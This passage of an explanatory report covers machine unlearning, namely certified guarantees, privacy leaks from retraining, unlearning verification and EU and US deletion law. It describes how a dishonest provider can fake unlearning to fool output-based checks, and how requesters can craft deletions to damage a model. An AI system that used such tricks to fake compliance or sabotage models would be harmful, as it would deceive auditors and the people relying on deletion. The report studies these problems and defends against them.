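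Stronger regularisation can give some protection, but it lowers accuracy. On Binary-MNIST, ten times as much regularisation raised the number of deletions handled under attack from about 8 to 512 but cut the model's accuracy by about three points. Marchant and colleagues also consider filtering out samples with a large influence, which would reject some honest data. They consider methods that never retrain as well, but doubt that such a method could maintain its guarantee indefinitely.

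### What retraining can reveal about other people

Every definition so far treats retraining as the ideal. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for a deletion. Its simplest example is again a median. A company publishes the median of five salaries (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand), which is 40. Alice, who earns 60, withdraws her data, and the company correctly publishes the new median, 30 (for an even number of values, the paper uses the lower of the middle two). Alice has learned another person's exact salary, which she couldn't have learned without the deletion.

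To address the possible objection that a median always discloses somebody's value, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. If the provider retrains perfectly after each deletion, however, an attacker who controls a tiny part of the data can reconstruct almost all of the rest. The number of samples the attacker needs must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

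A related attack needs many more samples but is easier to follow. The provider counts how often each value occurs in its dataset and publishes how many values have a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed many copies of every possible value, always a multiple of three. To find out whether someone else's data include the value 17, they withdraw two copies of it. Their remaining copies now leave remainder 1, so the count for 17 leaves remainder 2 only if one other person has contributed a 17. In that case the published figure goes up by one. The attacker then withdraws a third copy, so that their copies are again a multiple of three, and moves on to another value. If the provider adds noise to the published figures, the attacker can test many values at once and combine the results. Only a large amount of noise stops this, and it would make the figures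 much less accurate.

This result shows that a certificate of closeness to retraining doesn't by itself guarantee privacy for everyone involved. The statistics were specially chosen, so it doesn't show that retraining an image classifier leaks its training set. Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement, under which someone who sees the first model and then submits deletions learns nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. Some existing unlearning methods meet this requirement, which protects the people whose data remains but doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

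### Certifying and verifying

A certificate is a proof about an algorithm. It doesn't show that a provider ran the algorithm, or that customers are using the resulting model. Checking this is called verification, and most methods that work on an ordinary service rely on the model's answers. For instance, they test whether the model has become less accurate or less confident on the deleted samples.

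*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can fool checks that rely on a model's outputs. If the request covers a whole class, the provider retrains only the last layer so that the model appears confused about that class. If the request covers individual images, the provider leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of the deleted images. When someone submits one of them, the provider returns the model's probabilities for a different image of the same class that was never in the training data. These tricks deceived the checks 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual images.

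Their own verifier compares the internal representations of the original and the unlearned model. It measures four things about each deleted image: which units respond to it, how far its representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and how well similar images still surround it. It makes the same measurements on comparable retained images, because any update shifts representations somewhat. The verifier accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the deleted images than chance would explain. It was correct in 98.9% of cases when classes were deleted and 94.9% when individual images were, and it rejected more than 99% of the faked deletions.

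The verifier needs some of the retained data and runnable copies of both models, in an environment that exposes their inner layers. Few customers could get that from a commercial provider, though a regulator or a contracted auditor might. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the environment outputs the representations accurately, and they do not address whether the provider then deploys the model it submitted.

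Passing this test is not evidence that the model is still accurate. The verifier checks for a change concentrated on the forget set, which could also appear in a model that had over-unlearned the deleted images and their neighbours.

### What a fuller certificate would record

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a pair, consisting of an update and a certificate. For the certificate to cover accuracy as well as removal, the provider would have to record at least the following:

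- which training records it removed, and how it matched them to the request
- the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the model they refer to as the baseline, and how many deletions they cover in total
- the conditions of the proof, including the type of loss, the noise, and whether requesters could see earlier versions of the model
- accuracy before and after the deletion, and the baseline's accuracy, for each class and for samples similar to the deleted ones
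- a hash of the parameters it deployed, and the result of any audit

Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the guarantee's parameters, because a company could otherwise advertise a guarantee that is too weak to mean anything. A company that used the first-order update to unlearn data from a deep network would have no valid $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ to publish.

The accuracy figures are themselves uncertain. To measure an accuracy near 80% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a provider needs about 6,100 test images for each class whose accuracy it guarantees. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. The baseline's accuracy is even harder to measure because the provider has to retrain the model. It could occasionally retrain for a sample of requests and report the typical difference in accuracy.

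The record should also include any training the provider did after the removal. The original guarantee still holds if that training used only the retain set and the provider chose the procedure without looking at the deleted samples. The guarantee makes the unlearned model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without those samples, and applying the same procedure to both can't make them easier to tell apart. Jasiorski and colleagues' "healing" doesn't meet the second condition when it picks replacements for their similarity to the deleted samples.

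## What does the law require of a provider that receives a suspicious request?

Under the European Union's GDPR, a provider normally has one month to act on a deletion request, and it can't refuse a suspicious one as abusive unless it can prove the abuse. But the GDPR protects only personal data and doesn't prescribe a deletion technique, so it rarely requires a provider to run the update that an over-unlearning attack exploits.

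### The right to erasure and its limits

Article 17 of the GDPR, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), lets people demand that a "controller" erase data about them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, sets out six grounds for such a demand in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Four could easily apply to training data:

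- the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis
- the person successfully objects to the processing
- the controller processed the data unlawfully

The other two cover data that another law requires the controller to erase, and data that online services collected from children on the basis of consent.

The law also has five exceptions, which let a controller keep data it needs for freedom of expression; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; or legal claims. None refers to a model's accuracy or the cost of deletion. The research exception comes closest, because it applies when erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A university might be able to rely on it for a scientific model, but a company selling predictions would have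 a weaker case.

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the controller can extend the one-month deadline by two months if a request is complex, and can ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. An identity check does little against over-unlearning, since the attacker may be who they say they are. Article 12(5) lets the controller charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive", but the controller has to demonstrate this. The GDPR doesn't define either term, as the National Law Review points out.

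Article 5(2) adds a general duty to be able to demonstrate compliance, so in practice a provider needs a record of what it deleted and why it refused any request. The EDPB found that some controllers kept no record of why they had relied on an exception, and that some applied exceptions without looking at the individual case. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the examples in the EDPB's report are much smaller. A Finnish parking company was fined €70,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a Dutch company was fined €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

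### Which company has to act?

In the service that Hu and colleagues describe, the developer keeps the training data, but the hosting company receives the deletion requests. The GDPR assigns duties according to what each company does. If the host only runs the model on the developer's instructions, the developer is the controller and must answer the request, and the host must help. If the host uses the model for its own purposes, it is also a controller.

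Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), each controller that develops or deploys an AI model must ensure that its own processing is lawful and be able to show it. A company that deploys someone else's model should check, for example, whether the training data came from a data breach or whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The opinion adds that a developer may have to notify the deploying company when it erases data.

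Hu and colleagues' attack depends on the host having only the user's upload to work with, and these rules weaken that premise. A developer that is the controller has the original photograph and can look it up, and it can't avoid its duty by passing requests to a company without the records. The GDPR lets people supply extra information when a controller can't otherwise identify them in its data, but the purpose of that information is to find the data.

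### Does the model itself have to change?

A provider's obligations depend first on whether the model still contains personal data. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data may have "absorbed" some of it into its parameters, and regulators must judge case by case whether it has. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

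If a model meets both conditions, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and deleting the photograph from the training database should be enough. But a provider can't simply declare its model anonymous. The opinion lists membership inference as one way a model can reveal information, so an image classifier that returns only class probabilities isn't automatically exempt.

If the model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure should in principle extend to the data in its parameters. The opinion doesn't prescribe how to remove that data. It mentions unlearning in a list of optional measures that can help a company justify training under "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The company could let people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data. It would then reproduce the problem and assess which unlearning techniques might solve it. A provider that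 acted only on reports it could reproduce would also screen out requests padded with invented facts, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest can be harmful.

It is less clear whether a provider can leave the parameters unchanged and only block certain outputs. A filter can stop customers from obtaining a person's data through ordinary queries. But the provider still holds the parameters and may be able to extract the data from them, and the EDPB's test includes the means available to the controller itself. On that reading, a filter alone wouldn't be erasure. The EDPB's opinion does list techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data among its examples of helpful measures, but it doesn't treat removal and suppression as legally equivalent.

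Regulators have stronger powers when the training was unlawful. They can order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model, but the order must be proportionate. They may weigh the seriousness of the infringement, the risks to individuals, the amount of data, the technical and financial feasibility of erasure, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Withdrawing consent doesn't give them these powers, because the earlier training remains lawful.

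The EDPB's later work has not settled the question. In 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. None of the seven recurring problems they identified concerns trained models. The most closely related problem is that some organisations "anonymise" data instead of deleting them, but mask only part of the information. In February 2026 the EDPB was still working on guidelines on anonymisation, which could clarify when a model falls outside the GDPR.

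### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in a Council of the EU press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two weeks earlier, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) had reported that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's coverage under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing rules therefore still applied at the start of December 2026.

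The Commission's proposal would make it easier to refuse abusive requests, but its new wording on abuse concerns requests for access, in which people ask to see their data. It would not directly affect someone who misused the right to erasure. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus*, a legal summary of the proposal, also describes the change as one about access requests. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objects that the change would weaken an important tool for uncovering unlawful processing. The proposal would also ease the burden of proof, so that a controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. That provision is not limited to access requests, so it could help a provider that suspected sabotage, if it survives the negotiations.

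Another proposed change could have mattered more to hosting companies. The Commission wanted to clarify that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the people concerned. A host with no training data might have used this to argue that the GDPR didn't apply to the parameters on its servers. But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they also want to make more personal data available for AI training. If companies relied less on consent as a result, more people would have to object to the processing instead of withdrawing their consent.

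### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information that it collected from them. Unlike the GDPR's right to erasure, this right doesn't cover information that the business obtained elsewhere, for instance by copying it from public websites. The business must verify who is asking and generally has 45 days to respond, with a possible 45-day extension. It can refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request, but, as in Europe, the burden of proof is on the business.

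The California statute is more explicit than the GDPR about trained models. Under an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. The amendment doesn't specify how to delete the information from such a system. The state's regulations accept deidentification as a form of deletion, so a provider might comply by making sure that its model can no longer reveal the information.

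The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy whole models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, settled allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite having promised to delete them. Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology. The settlement required it to delete the deactivated users' photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

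These orders punish a company's conduct and don't give individuals a right to have a model changed. They also don't expose a model to over-unlearning, because no user chooses a forget set and the company doesn't run an approximate update. But a provider that promised its users deletion and then rejected honest requests as suspicious could face a similar complaint.

### An altered file

Suppose a user requests deletion by uploading a photograph of their own face, with the pixels changed so that unlearning the file would damage the model. Article 17 covers the data that the provider holds about this person, which did not include the altered file before the upload. The provider has to delete the original photograph, and also the upload once it is no longer needed. But the right to erasure does not oblige the provider to calculate a gradient from whatever file the user sends. Unlearning the provider's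 own stored copy, as Huang and colleagues propose, fits the law better than unlearning the upload.

Two provisions of EU law also give the provider reason to check an upload before letting it change a model, although neither mentions deletion requests. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for systems that process personal data, including their integrity and resilience. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their performance, and it mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples.

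A mismatch doesn't justify rejecting the whole request, because an honest person's re-saved photograph can also fail an exact check. It is safer to ignore the altered pixels and look for the original. If the provider needs time to investigate, the EDPB suggests restricting the use of the data in the meantime. This is simple for a stored photograph, but it is unclear what restriction would mean for one photograph's influence on a model already in use.

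### A genuine sample withdrawn in bad faith

Many attacks in the research literature would fail earlier because they don't involve the requester's personal data. A photograph of an airplane normally isn't personal data, although the record linking it to a user's account is. The condensed images in Ma and colleagues' attack are synthetic, and an image that summarises thousands of trucks doesn't relate to any person. Li and colleagues' attacker asks the provider to delete entities chosen from a public database, but companies and medical terms have no rights under the GDPR, and a person normally can't demand that a stranger's data be erased. A provider that accepts such requests does so under its own policy and can set stricter conditions.

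The harder case is when the requester submits a real, unaltered photograph of their own face to damage the model. Article 17 applies whatever the requester's motive, so the provider would have to show that the request was excessive under Article 12(5). The leading judgment on excessive requests is Brillen Rottler, from March 2026, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a request for access.

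The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) describes a man in Austria who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The company refused, citing reports that he regularly did this to obtain compensation, and he claimed at least €1,000. The Court ruled that even a first request can be excessive if the controller proves abusive intent. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon they made the request, and how they behaved. A pattern of similar requests and compensation claims can also be relevant.

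These criteria would fit someone who contributed photographs only to withdraw them, especially if they had done the same to other providers. The definition of abuse in the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026) is broad enough to include sabotage, because it covers requests made for a purpose other than asserting one's rights under the GDPR. Gaining an artificial advantage is only an example. Article 12(5) applies to erasure as well as access, but the Court said controllers can use this exception only in exceptional cases.

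The CJEU's general test for abuse of rights, developed in other areas of law, has two parts. The subjective part is that the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it, and the objective part is that the purpose of the rule was not achieved. When a provider deletes someone's genuine photograph, the purpose of Article 17 is achieved, whatever the person wanted. A court might therefore decide that the request was valid and that the provider's choice of method caused the damage. The CJEU has not yet applied the test to a request intended to harm a model.

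Lawyers also disagree about how much the judgment changes. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* gives the person's intent more weight than the number of data subject access requests (DSARs). Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* expects a limited practical effect in typical cases. The second view seems more realistic for unlearning, because honest users also withdraw unusual samples and a provider would therefore need evidence about the person's behaviour.

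A provider doesn't need grounds to refuse a suspicious request if it can comply safely. It can remove the sample from its database and retrain the model, or test an approximate update on a copy of the model before applying it. The GDPR allows up to three months for a complex request, which would be enough time to retrain many smaller models.

### An honest request that harms accuracy

If an honest person has a valid ground for erasure, the provider can't refuse just because its unlearning method would damage the model. The request isn't abusive, and none of the five exceptions to the right to erasure covers such damage. The provider chose an imprecise method, so it bears the consequences and may have to use a better one.

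The answer is less certain when the provider trained the model on the basis of legitimate interests and the person objects. The provider can keep using the data if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. It could argue, for example, that deleting a few records would make a hospital's model unsafe for patients with a rare disease. This argument would be stronger if a model retrained without those records also became less accurate, because the missing data would then be the cause. If only the approximate unlearning method caused the damage, the obvious reply is that the provider should retrain the model.

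In the EDPB's opinion, a regulator considers technical and financial feasibility when deciding what to order after an infringement. This proportionality assessment doesn't give a company a general right to refuse expensive deletions.

A provider that rolls back a failed update restores old parameters that may still contain the person's data, so the EDPB's advice on ordinary back-ups is relevant. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may be inadvisable, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them as far as possible when they restore a system. California's regulations likewise let a business postpone deletion from a back-up until it restores the data to an active system. By the same reasoning, a rollback would give the provider time to find another way to delete the data, but the request would remain open.

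### How close is the threat to practice?

Huang and colleagues judged the immediate risk low in 2024, when few providers had deployed unlearning. Few public services appear to use it even now, although there is little evidence about what companies do internally.

OpenAI lets people ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. In 2024, a public figure complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him. According to the privacy group noyb, which brought the complaint, OpenAI said it could block information but not correct it. Blocking leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a malicious blocking request can't cause over-unlearning.

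Filters can still remove too much. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The company could correct this by changing the filter, without repairing the model.

Some companies sell unlearning. Hirundo, an Israeli start-up, offers it to businesses that want to remove data or unwanted behaviour from their own models. The model's owner chooses what to remove, but the risk would return if the owner passed on its users' deletion requests without checking them.

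There is no public report of an over-unlearning attack on a live service. This is weak evidence that attacks haven't happened, since a provider could easily mistake one for an ordinary failure of its unlearning method. Regulators' data don't help much either. More than half of the 764 controllers in the EDPB's survey were public bodies, and about 70% of all respondents received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. At that volume, an organisation with a small model could retrain it for each request instead of using approximate unlearning.
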